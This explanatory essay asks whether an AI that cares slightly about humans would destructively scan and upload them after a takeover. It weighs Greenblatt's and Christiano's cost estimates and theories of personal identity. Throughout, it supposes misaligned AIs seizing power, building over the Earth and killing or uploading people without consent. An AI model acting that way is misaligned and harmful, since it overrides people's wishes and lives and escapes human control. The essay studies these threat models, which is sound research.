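# Would uploading or copying people satisfy an AI's care for them?

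## Kinds of care, kinds of copying and views of survival

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer, usually by scanning the brain and running a working model of it. Nobody can do it yet. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as something people might choose to do to outlive their bodies. It also comes up in discussions of advanced AI, where the concern is that an AI that had taken control of the world might upload people without asking them, because it cared about them a little but wanted to use the planet for other things.

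Suppose an AI controls the world's resources and plans to build over the whole surface of the Earth. It cares about humans only enough to give up a very small share of those resources for their sake. Keeping their bodies alive would slow it down, and running their minds on computers would require it to give up less. So it scans everyone, which destroys their brains, runs a computer process from each scan in a simulated town, and builds over the Earth. Ana, a retired bus driver, always said that she wanted to die in her own bed, and the process made from her scan remembers saying so.

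Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, sketch a version of this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They offer it as an example, not a prediction. Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful about what slight care could do, but in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* he too accepts that an AI that cared very little about people might wreck the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan and upload them.

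Whether the AI would count its care as satisfied and whether Ana would have survived are separate questions. The first depends on what the AI's care is about, and the second on what a person is, regardless of the AI's opinion. The AI might be content with its simulated town even though everyone it scanned is dead and everyone in the town is a new person. Or Ana might live on in the town while the AI has failed by its own standard, because she never wanted to go there. Survival also doesn't make the outcome good. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the first digital humans to master their simulated environment become its permanent dictators.

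It is easy to confuse whether a person consents to being uploaded with whether they survive it. In his estimates of how many people would die, Greenblatt counts an upload without consent as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, and does not count an upload that the person accepts. That is a sensible way to count harms, but it uses consent to decide who has survived. If a person goes where their body goes, Ana dies even if she consents, whereas if a person goes where their mind goes, she survives even if she objects.

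### Emulations and how an AI might make them

The process that starts from Ana's scan is an emulation, meaning a computer process that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely generate a plausible, invented answer. An emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. They treat accuracy as a separate matter of degree, so a poor model can still count as an emulation, but Ana needs an accurate one.

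Nobody knows how much detail a good emulation needs. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or it might also have to include hormones, supporting cells and individual molecules. As of late 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but nobody had recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that emulating a human brain was a few decades away. The scenario assumes the AI has the technology.

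The definition covers only how emulations think and act, so it does not grant that they feel anything. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sorts philosophers into biological theorists, who hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, and functionalists, who hold that the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness. He leans towards the functionalists. If the biological theorists are right, nothing in the simulated town is conscious, so no emulation there could be Ana or anyone else.

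There are several ways to get from a person to an emulation, and they leave different things behind.

In a destructive upload, such as Ana's, the AI scans the person's brain in a way that destroys it and then runs an emulation from the scan. The scanning is similar to how neuroscientists map brain wiring today. They fix a dead animal's brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section with an electron microscope and trace the neurons from one image to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this procedure is inherently destructive.

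Copying a person who stays alive requires a scanner that leaves the brain unharmed, and Chalmers saw no such technology coming soon. If it existed, the AI could make an emulation of Ana while the original Ana went home. The two would have the same memories up to the scan and lead different lives after it.

In gradual replacement, an emulation replaces the brain part by part while the person goes on functioning. The roboticist Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, imagined this as an operation on a patient who is awake. A robot surgeon examines a clump of about a hundred neurons, writes a program that models it, and wires the program in beside it. The patient uses a button to switch back and forth between the clump and the program. If switching changes nothing, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next, until none of the brain is left. A destructive upload also leaves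 no biological brain, but here the patient talks to the surgeon throughout. Chalmers describes a variant in which tiny devices each learn to mimic one neuron and then take its place.

An AI might also record the structure of people's brains and store these scans without running them, like the backup tapes that Moravec recommended as insurance against accidents. Soares, replying to comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. Chalmers considers rebuilding a person from incomplete records, such as surviving brain scans, video, writings and the testimony of friends, and thinks that a superintelligent AI might reconstruct much of the person from these.

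Alteration is a change to the person's mind or character, and it can happen with or without any of these procedures. An AI could edit Ana's emulation, since a program is easy to read and rewrite, or it could rewire her living brain. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to change them somewhat. They compare it to human conservationists, who might well remove parasites and mosquitoes that kill children from the nature they preserve.

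### What the care might be about

The phrase "cares a little about humans" describes how much an AI cares, but not what it cares about. It could care about at least three different things, and whether what happened to Ana satisfies that care depends on which one it is.

The AI might care for particular people, in which case an equally good substitute would not satisfy it, much as a new child would not make up to a parent for a lost one. Such an AI would think it had done right by Ana only if it believed that the emulation in the town was Ana, and that depends on what it thinks a person is. If it thinks people are patterns of information, it will see the scan as moving her to a new home, but if it thinks they are living bodies, it will see the scan as killing her and won't do it out of care for her. It could also be wrong about what a person is, and kill her while sincerely believing that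 it was looking after her.

The AI might instead care that people get what they want. *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay on what niceness towards other agents consists in, describes a similar kind of care. A nice agent gives weight to the preferences of those it deals with, so their not wanting to die is in itself a reason not to kill them. Ana wanted to die in her own bed. That counts against the scan whether or not she survives it, and an AI that cares in this way has failed her at least in part. But the AI could still excuse the scan if the emulation wakes up and likes the town, by deciding that this later preference is the one to honour. *If Anyone Builds It* lists many such unresolved problems. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant any wish within an energy budget, including ruinous ones, or govern by the values of the 2020s for ever.

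An AI might instead care that humans or human-like minds exist, without minding which ones. The town would satisfy this AI, and would do so equally well if an invented bus driver lived in Ana's flat. The AI would have a reason to scan Ana only if real brains were a convenient source of human-like minds. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he does not count an optimised facsimile of humanity as a case in which the AI spares us. He seems right about that, because such an AI has no concern for Ana herself that her death could frustrate.

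These AIs would be hard to tell apart in ordinary circumstances. As long as having human minds around requires keeping actual people alive, and pleasing Ana requires being good to her, all of them may treat her well. Their differences would show once people could be copied. An AI could also have a mixture of these concerns, or one that fits none of the descriptions neatly.

### The same person and a person exactly alike

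Much of the confusion about copies comes from two meanings of the word "same". Things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. Chalmers illustrates the difference with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has all his qualities and, on Chalmers's view of consciousness, the same conscious states. But they are two people, so either could be killed while the other survived, and the twin's survival would at best be some consolation for Chalmers's death.

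Whether Ana survives is a question of numerical identity, meaning whether anyone in the town is her. Resemblance doesn't settle it, however close. (Physically the resemblance is slight, since an emulation preserves a brain's organisation in quite different material.) Big changes don't settle it either. Eric Olson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* that when people call someone who has lost her memory or changed her character "a different person", they assume that she still exists and is the one who changed. So when an AI alters someone, how different the result is and whether the original person still exists are separate questions.

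Olson also separates what makes someone the same person from how others find out. Matching fingerprints may convince a court that the accused is the burglar, but they aren't what makes someone the burglar. The emulation in the town remembers Ana's childhood and answers to her name. Some philosophers would treat those memories like fingerprints, as evidence that could mislead. Others think memories with the right history are part of being Ana.

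### Four views of survival

On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives if a later person is linked to them, in the right causal way, by overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The chains are needed because people forget. In Olson's example, an old woman remembers her career as a lawyer but has forgotten a library fine she paid as a student, which she still remembered when she was a lawyer. She counts as the same person as the student because the lawyer's memories link them. The later states of mind must also depend on the earlier ones in an appropriate way, and supporters of the view disagree about which ways are appropriate. Sydney Shoemaker accepts that a person can move from one brain to another by having their mental contents copied, and Peter Unger does not, so they could disagree about Ana. Many supporters also require that there be only one such successor.

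On the biological view, a person is a living human organism and survives only as long as that organism does. Memory and character play no part in survival. Each of us was once an embryo with no mind, and could survive in a vegetative state without one. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into another woman's skull, most supporters would say that the other woman had received a new organ and that Ana was the organism left without a brain. In the AI's scenario, Ana dies when her body does, and the emulation is somebody or something else.

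On the pattern view, a person is a pattern of information or organisation and survives wherever that pattern is realised. Moravec called this "pattern identity" and compared a person to a message, which remains a single message however many books print it and is lost only when the last copy is lost. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, gives the usual argument for the view, though he does not trust it himself. The argument is that a person is their mind, a mind is a pattern of information processing, and a change of medium does not harm information. The view resembles the psychological-continuity view but requires less, since in its simplest form the pattern's history does not matter. The inventor Kurzweil (2023), in *Who am I + What am I*, is drawn to the pattern view but does not fully accept it. He observes that his molecules come and go and only the pattern persists, yet he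 denies that a copy made while he slept would be him.

On the further-fact view, survival depends on something beyond bodily and psychological facts, such as a soul. Olson describes a related view, anticriterialism, on which bodily and mental continuity are evidence that a person has persisted but do not always guarantee it. Ana's emulation might then match her in every respect a scanner could check and still not be Ana. Gäb has a similar worry but does not commit himself to the existence of souls. He wants to know whether the upload's experiences would be his, and he thinks no one has a theory that could settle the question.

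Philosophers are divided among these views. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. He gives no separate figure for the pattern view. The survey included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate out of new matter, but none about uploading. On the teletransporter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Supporters of a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%. Supporters of a further-fact view were more divided, with 47% favouring death and 33% survival.

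## What it would cost to keep people alive, and what uploading would save

An AI that cares only slightly about Ana has little reason to scan her unless it would give up less by doing so than by leaving her alive. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tries to estimate the difference. He imagines that misaligned AIs (those whose aims go badly against what their developers intended) have seized effectively all power and are expanding their industry as fast as they can. They would give up the most by preserving the Earth's environment, less by keeping people's bodies alive, perhaps in shelters on a ruined planet, and the least by keeping people only as uploads.

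All of these options would take only a tiny share of the resources the AIs could eventually use, which include other galaxies. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of those resources. Uploads might take more like a trillionth. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of aims, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

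Even so, Greenblatt expects about half of the people now living to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. (He does not count people as dead if they are uploaded in a way they would accept.) He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else would compensate them for it, and 20% likely that a small motivation would not be enough. Together, these give roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough. After some adjustments, including a 30% chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He later raised these estimates to about 35% and 25% in the discussion under the Redwood Research notes.

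The other deaths in Greenblatt's estimate have little to do with the cost of keeping people alive. AIs might kill people because that makes the takeover easier, or because they want people dead or drastically changed, and slight care would do little to stop them. He calls the notes low-effort, and the percentages are guesses. The ranking of costs is more useful here because it doesn't depend on those percentages.

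### Why delay costs more than upkeep

Greenblatt argues that when an AI keeps people alive, it mainly loses time at the start, and that feeding and housing them afterwards hardly counts. He was replying to a commenter on the Redwood Research notes, who had expected this upkeep to matter more and was surprised that keeping people alive for generations would take only about a thousand times the resources needed to store them. Greenblatt answered that giving humans a whole star after a few decades would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources.

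An AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of any probe launched from here. This happens over billions of years, so a year's delay loses only a very small share of them.

Greenblatt thinks an AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume. He guesses that this would take less than a year and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact and doing more of the building in space would probably delay the AI by less than a year, and in any case by less than three years. Christiano also guesses that keeping the Earth livable enough for people to survive would cause a delay closer to a month than a year.

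But uploading takes time too, because the AI has to round people up and scan them before its industry kills them. In the same discussion, Greenblatt says that this delay seems comparable to the delay for shelters. That is hard to reconcile with his figure of a trillionth. If a year's delay means giving up a billionth, giving up a trillionth allows a delay of about nine hours, which is little time to scan eight billion people unless most of the scanning can happen while the industry keeps growing. So a billionth is best treated as an upper limit on what uploading would save, and the real saving could be much smaller.

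### When an AI would choose uploads

Let v_B be the share of its resources that an AI would give up to have people alive in their bodies, and v_U the share it would give up to have them as uploads. Let c_B and c_U be what the two options cost. If bodies are worth their cost to the AI at all, it keeps them when v_B − c_B is greater than v_U − c_U, or in other words when

v_B − v_U > c_B − c_U.

The left side is how much more the AI values living bodies than uploads, and the right side is how much it saves by uploading. If bodies require 10⁻⁹ and uploads require 10⁻¹², uploading saves almost 10⁻⁹.

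Suppose the AI would give up a millionth (10⁻⁶) of its resources to keep people alive. Doing so takes only a thousandth of that, 10⁻⁹, which uploading would save. If the AI values uploads 99% as much as living people, it would give up 10⁻⁸ to keep people in their bodies. That is ten times the saving, so Ana stays alive. At 99.95%, it would give up only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the saving, so it scans her. The two options break even at 99.9%.

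| Share the AI would give up for living people | What it does |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Uploads them only if it values uploads at more than about 99.9999% of living people |
| 10⁻⁶ | Uploads them only above about 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁸ | Uploads them only above about 90% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Cannot justify keeping bodies, and uploads people if it values uploads at more than 1% of living people |
| 10⁻¹³ | Saves nobody, unless it values uploads far more than living people |

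Christiano makes a similar point without the algebra. He accepts that the difference between living people and stored brain-states matters if an AI would devote only a trillionth of its resources to kindness, but at a billionth he doesn't think the humans have to die. The table supports this, as long as the AI clearly prefers living people to uploads.

If the AI values the two equally, the left side of the condition is zero no matter how much the AI cares. An AI that would give up half the universe for Ana would still scan her to save a billionth of it.

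How close v_U is to v_B therefore matters more than how large either is. How close they are depends on what the AI cares about and, if it cares for Ana in particular, on whether it thinks the upload is her.

An AI could even value uploads more than people in their bodies. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes suggests that an AI might offer people a far higher standard of living as uploads, and thinks that uploads would be easier to trade. If the AI expected to meet aliens who would pay for humans, it could sell uploads to many kinds of buyer and rebuild the solar system later for those who wanted it. It would lose only the buyers who insisted on the original, uninterrupted solar system. Such an AI might upload everyone even if keeping them in their bodies took no more resources.

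### Whether the saving is too small to matter

Some people who think an AI might care slightly about humans also think uploading would save too little to affect what it does. They argue that with so many galaxies to use, an AI that cared enough to save people's minds would surely use slightly more resources to save their bodies, especially if they asked it to. Greenblatt leans this way. He expects that much of an AI's effort to keep people alive would come from wanting to give them what they want, and he finds it natural that such an AI would upload people who consider uploading death only if it had no better option.

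The argument gets stronger if uploading saves less than a billionth. Suppose that sheltering people delays the AI by a month more than scanning them would, and that the AI loses a billionth for each year of delay. Uploading then saves about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. An AI that would give up a millionth for living people would upload them only if it valued uploads more than about 99.99% as much as living people. An AI that minded at all about destroying Ana's body would probably value her upload less than that.

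This argument covers AIs that value uploads almost as much as living people, but not AIs that value them exactly as much. Exact equality follows if the AI thinks the upload is Ana, so it wouldn't take a coincidence. Philosophers who accept the pattern view don't usually think a person is worth slightly less after changing hardware. For an AI that agrees with them, any saving, however small, would be enough to favor uploading.

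### Slight care and a billionth of everything

A different objection is that an AI could care slightly about people without being willing to use a billionth of its resources on them. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes compares this to shopping for fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, unless they also want variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with humans in it but want the extra galaxy more.

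Greenblatt answers that he would call this a slight preference. Someone who cares slightly, as he uses the term, is willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of their resources even after learning that they are extremely rich. He thinks people often care this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critic thinks this is a human failure to respond to large numbers, which a superintelligent AI probably wouldn't share.

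A commenter on the Redwood Research version of the notes imagines an AI whose care for each person has a fixed size. It loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains a thousand units from each star it uses for its own purposes. The commenter expects this AI to spare people, since eight billion lives are worth far more to it than the solar system. But if sparing people means giving up a galaxy, that is more than twelve stars per person, and the AI values each person at only a thousandth of a star. It would not give up a trillionth of its resources to upload people either, because that is still about an eightieth of a star per person.

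Now suppose it cared a hundred times as much, so that each person was worth a tenth of a star to it. It still would not keep people's bodies alive, but it would upload everyone if it thought uploading counted as sparing them. So the objection makes survival less likely, but it also makes the upload scenario more likely relative to the one in which Ana keeps her body, because some AIs will care enough to give up the resources needed for uploading but not the larger amount needed to keep bodies alive.

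Nobody has evidence that would settle which form an AI's care would take. Humans show that minds can care in Greenblatt's sense, but not that training an AI would produce one that does. He later estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He is more hopeful about trade with others who want humans to survive. If AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for something else, he puts the chance that the trade would be worth that much to them at about 75%.

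### Impatience and competition

The estimates so far assume an AI that doesn't mind waiting and has no rivals. An AI that would give up only a millionth of what it values to keep people alive won't wait a month for them if it is so impatient that the delay would lose it more than that. Greenblatt accepts this, but he points out in the Redwood Research notes that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to make a deal with humans.

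Competition is perhaps the bigger worry. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano observes that going a couple of days faster barely changes the total the AIs get, but may let one of them take a much larger share from the others. He considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Each AI might be willing to give up a billionth of its share to keep people alive, but would lose much more of it by stopping to do so.

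Neither problem clearly favours uploads, because scanning also takes time. If scanning everyone takes longer than building shelters, an AI in a hurry has a reason to build shelters instead. It might also save only the people it can reach quickly, or nobody.

If the AI also cares about whales and chimpanzees nearly as much as about humans, protecting them all would take far more resources, and separating animals from the ecosystems they live in may be slow. The AI might also never get round to saving anyone. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that need few resources and have nothing to do with their other work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail people in this way.

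### Matter and energy

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the upload scenario, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the AI digitises everyone because it decides it can't spare much physical matter for humans. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes gives a calculation that seems to support this. The commenter allows each person a hundred times their own weight, about eight tonnes, and assumes an AI could get 10³⁵ operations per second out of each kilogram, which they consider a plausible lower bound on what is achievable. One person's matter could then perform about 10³⁹ operations in a second, which the commenter equates to some three billion years of work by all the computers now in existence. The commenter concludes that people won't keep their bodies after a takeover.

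The number is enormous because the assumed computers are so good, but they would work just as well if made from other matter. Eight tonnes each for eight billion people is about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms, or roughly a hundred-billionth of the mass of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares's example starts with an AI that devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to people, and such an AI could spare that much matter many times over. Their scenario is easier to believe if the AI makes no distinction between people and digitised people, since even a trivial saving would then be enough reason to digitise them.

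Energy is a poor reason to upload people too, at least with present hardware. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses around 20. An emulation's power use would depend on how many operations it needs each second and how many its hardware performs per joule. The number of operations needed is unknown because it depends on how much detail the emulation has to include.

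Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations a second. On a chip that performs 10¹² operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of AI chips in the mid-2020s, it would use a million watts, as much as ten thousand living people. The hardware would have to be ten thousand times more efficient just to match one body. Brains run on 20 watts, which suggests that such efficiency is possible. An emulation on hardware as efficient as a brain would save about 80 watts per person, plus the energy used to grow food and keep people warm.

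For an AI with the Sun's whole output, these differences in power use would matter little. Eight billion bodies use about two parts in 10¹⁵ of that output, and even eight billion emulations using a million watts each would need only about two parts in 10¹¹. Early in its expansion, though, the AI might have only the Earth's resources, and those emulations would then need about a twentieth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. An AI with inefficient chips and little power to spare might do better to scan people, store the scans and run them later.

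## Scanning that destroys the body and runs an emulation

An AI that thinks the emulation is Ana will scan her even if that saves very little, so it matters whether the AI is right. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar machine. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a traveller to Mars who enters a cubicle and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record goes by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The man who steps out remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

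Some people think this is just a fast way to travel. Others think the traveller dies when he presses the button and that the man on Mars, whom Parfit calls his Replica, is someone else. Asking the Replica won't settle who is right, because he would claim to be the traveller in either case. The traveller takes comfort from his wife, who has used the machine often and is healthy, but a perfect replica of her would be just as healthy.

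The teletransporter's Replica has a living human brain, while Ana's emulation runs on a computer. Chalmers says the teletransporter preserves physical organisation, but uploading preserves only functional organisation, meaning which parts affect which others and how. So anyone who thinks the teletransporter kills the traveller has at least as much reason to think the scan kills Ana. Someone who thinks the traveller survives still has to ask whether a computer could be conscious.

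The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that such cases could teach anyone much, because people developed the words "same person" for ordinary needs. Parfit answers that the cases show what people believe about themselves, not just about words. Critics have suspected that people judge these cases inconsistently, but *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports experiments that found no sign of this. An AI with a working scanner could not dismiss the problem as too strange to consider.

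### Continuity and its causes

Parfit starts from direct connections between a person's mind at one time and at another. Ana, for example, remembers her first day on the buses, means to visit her sister because she decided to last week, and still has most of the beliefs and habits she had yesterday. Psychological connectedness means having such direct connections, and it comes in degrees. It is strong if there are at least half as many connections over a day as there are over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

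If the scan is accurate, the emulation passes this test easily. On its first morning it has about as many connections to Ana as she would have had to her earlier self if she had woken in her own bed. But the connections must also have the right kind of cause. Parfit's Narrow version of the psychological-continuity view requires the normal cause, which for memory is the continued existence of the brain that formed it. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest allows any cause at all. Ana therefore dies on the Narrow version but survives on the other two, as long as the emulation is conscious and there is only one of it.

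Parfit thinks the cause is unimportant if the effect is the same. If artificial eyes gave a blind person ordinary visual experiences, he argues, it would be foolish to refuse them because the experiences had an unusual cause. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that Parfit invites us to compare survival with sight but gives no argument for doing so, and one is needed because in other cases the cause is crucial. A forged will may match the real one word for word, but it is invalid because the dead woman never signed it. Deciding whether survival is more like sight or a signature is about as hard as deciding whether Ana survives, so neither comparison helps much.

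### Whether identity is what matters

Ana might lose nothing worth caring about even if the emulation is not her. Parfit's argument for this claim is about dividing a brain, and he recalls in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that research on split-brain patients drew him into philosophy.

Some people survive a stroke that destroys one hemisphere of the brain. Suppose that Ana would also survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into another body. Then she should survive if they moved one hemisphere and destroyed the other. Now suppose they move the two hemispheres into two different bodies, and two women wake up with her memories and character. The women are two different people, so Ana can't be both of them, and there is no reason to say she is one rather than the other. It seems to follow that she is neither. Yet if either operation had failed, Ana would have survived as the other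 woman, and her relation to that woman would have been the same as it is now.

Parfit thinks a second success can't make the outcome as bad as death. He concludes that people have reason to care about Relation R rather than identity, which seems important only because it normally goes along with Relation R. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and for this purpose Parfit accepts any cause.

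On this view, the scan does Ana little harm as far as survival goes, whether or not the emulation is her. Parfit says that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". People hope that their future selves will be them in some especially deep way, but he thinks this isn't true even in ordinary life. Judged by that hope, ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and replicated. He didn't expect his arguments ever to remove all his doubts about pressing the button that would destroy and replicate him.

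In the divided-brain case, though, each of the two women has half of Ana's living brain, while none of it survives the scan. Someone could agree that identity isn't what matters and still think it matters that some of her brain survives.

### Ana as an animal

*An Argument for Animalism* (Olson, 2003) is the best-known defence of the biological view. The argument starts with the human animal sitting in Ana's chair. That animal is thinking, since it has a healthy human brain and is using it. But Ana is the only thinker in the chair, so Ana is the animal.

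To reject the conclusion, someone has to accept one of three uncomfortable claims: that there is no animal in the chair, that the animal doesn't think, or that two beings in the chair are thinking the same thoughts. If there were two thinkers, each would believe on the same evidence that she was the person and not the animal, and Ana could never find out which she was. Many psychological theorists reply that a person and her body are related like a statue and its clay, and that the animal thinks only in the sense that it makes up a person who does. This avoids counting two separate minds, but people have to accept a substantial theory to avoid saying that they are animals.

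If Ana is an animal, she survives only if that animal does. In the scanner her breathing and circulation stop, and no organism starts up again anywhere else. The computer receives a lot of information about the animal but no part of it. So on this view Ana dies, and the emulation is a new inhabitant of the town who sincerely remembers driving a bus but never did. Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, compares replicas of people to a perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone, which would still be a different stone.

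Olson illustrates the problem with two societies that each have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to put many questions to a replica, because it feels that Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself back, to attract visitors. Both would load the same information into the same sort of computer, and neither could do anything differently to ensure that one got the replica and the other got the original. Olson takes this to conflict with the difference between an original and a copy. A supporter of uploading could answer that both societies would get Wittgenstein and that the British can't have what they want. That answer is easier to believe if a person is like a novel, which is the same novel in every copy, than if a person is like a stone.

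Olson also finds it hard to say what would arrive in the computer. If the right program could turn the computer itself into a person, then uploading Ana would produce two people with the same thoughts: Ana, who used to be in a human body, and the computer, which used to be an unthinking machine. To avoid this, those who believe Ana moves into the computer have to say that the computer itself never thinks and that she somehow inhabits it. This resembles the problem of the animal in the chair.

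### The reply from brain transplants

Psychological theorists object to what the biological view implies about brain transplants. Suppose surgeons move only Ana's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain on which her memories and character depend, into another woman's head. Ana's body keeps its brainstem, so it still breathes. The biological view implies that this mindless body is Ana and that the woman who wakes up asking for Ana's sister is not. Most people find that very hard to believe.

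A biological theorist can draw on Parfit to say that Ana might reasonably care about the woman who wakes up, even though that woman isn't her. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) similarly raises the possibility that uploading might serve people's interests just as well even if it could not move them to a computer. So someone can think that the scan kills Ana and still be unsure how bad that is for her.

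But the transplant case differs from the scan, because the surgeons move Ana's actual brain while the AI destroys it. Parfit describes, but does not accept, a view he calls the Physical Criterion, on which people survive as long as enough of their brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person and there is no branching. On that view, Ana survives the transplant and dies in the scanner. So the transplant case is a reason to doubt that people are whole organisms, but it is no evidence that information alone can carry a person from one place to another, and a psychological theorist needs another argument for that claim.

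### Patterns and their instances

On Moravec's pattern view, a person is information, so the scan has nothing else to carry over to the computer. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, explain this with the distinction between a type, such as a novel, and its tokens, the copies on people's shelves. Ana's brain before the scan and the computer after it would be two tokens of the same type, and Ana is that type.

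The problem is that a type can have many tokens at once. Suppose the AI runs Ana's scan on two computers, and the two emulations live in different places. If both are Ana, they are the same person, because things identical to the same thing are identical to each other. But one can be happy while the other is in pain, so they are two people and can't both be Ana.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, or type, as a novel is, and that a person could then have many instances, just as a novel has many copies. The leading theories of personal identity assume instead that a mind is a concrete particular, like a stone or a dog. It is hard to see how Ana could be a type, since she gets hungry and falls asleep and types do neither. If she were a type, an AI that ran a thousand emulations of her and deleted all but one would not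 have killed anyone.

Psychological theorists usually handle double uploads by allowing only one successor, so Ana survives if she is uploaded to one computer but not if she is uploaded to two. Olson finds this arbitrary, because switching on a second computer in another building would decide whether the person in the first was Ana, even though the second has no effect on the first. Wiley and Koene prefer to say that a person can split into several descendants, each with an equal claim to continue the original.

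Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, objects that keeping a person's pattern can't be enough for survival, because more than one being could have that pattern. She suggests also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, as ordinary objects do. Writing with Joseph Corabi, in a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, she objects that an uploaded person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the places in between. Wiley and Koene reply that minds don't have locations, so they don't need to travel. That reply works for an abstract mind, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that people have locations, as Ana does when she is in her kitchen.

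The philosopher Michael Hauskeller doubts that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, or any at all. He sees even less reason to think it would be the same self. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* supports his general point that having the same mental content need not make two minds the same person. Two strangers could have exactly the same thoughts and memories and still be two people. A pattern theorist can answer that Ana and her emulation aren't strangers, because the emulation came from her. But this answer makes survival depend partly on history, which the simplest form of the pattern view leaves out.

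### Replacing the brain one per cent at a time

Chalmers has an argument for survival that doesn't require people to be abstract. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1% of Ana's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old part did, until after 100 months there is no biological brain left. Replacing 1% this way doesn't seem to turn her into somebody else, so the woman after one month is Ana, the woman after two months is the woman after one, and so on. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, so the woman with the silicon brain is Ana.

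If Ana survives over 100 months, it is hard to see why she wouldn't survive the same replacements over a few hours, with the surgeon swapping one neuron at a time. Chalmers supposes that she stays conscious throughout. Swapping one neuron doesn't interrupt her stream of consciousness, so a single stream continues through the whole operation, and he regards this as an extremely strong reason to think that the same person is there at the end. The operation can then be shortened to minutes and then to seconds. At the limit, the surgeon replaces the whole brain at once, which is an instant destructive upload.

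If a critic says that one of the 1% replacements kills Ana, the surgeon can divide that 1% into smaller parts and ask again, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron killed her. But everyone loses neurons in ordinary life. If a single neuron can make the difference between life and death, Chalmers says, people may be dying all the time without noticing.

Or the critic could say that survival comes in degrees. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Perhaps Ana similarly dies a little with each replacement and is gone by the end. Chalmers answers that the matter in a normal brain also changes over the years, and nobody thinks this slowly kills people. Supporters of the biological view can reject the comparison, because an organism makes food part of its own living tissue and doesn't do that with silicon. They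 could say that the living animal shrinks as the surgeon works and dies when too little of it is left to keep itself going.

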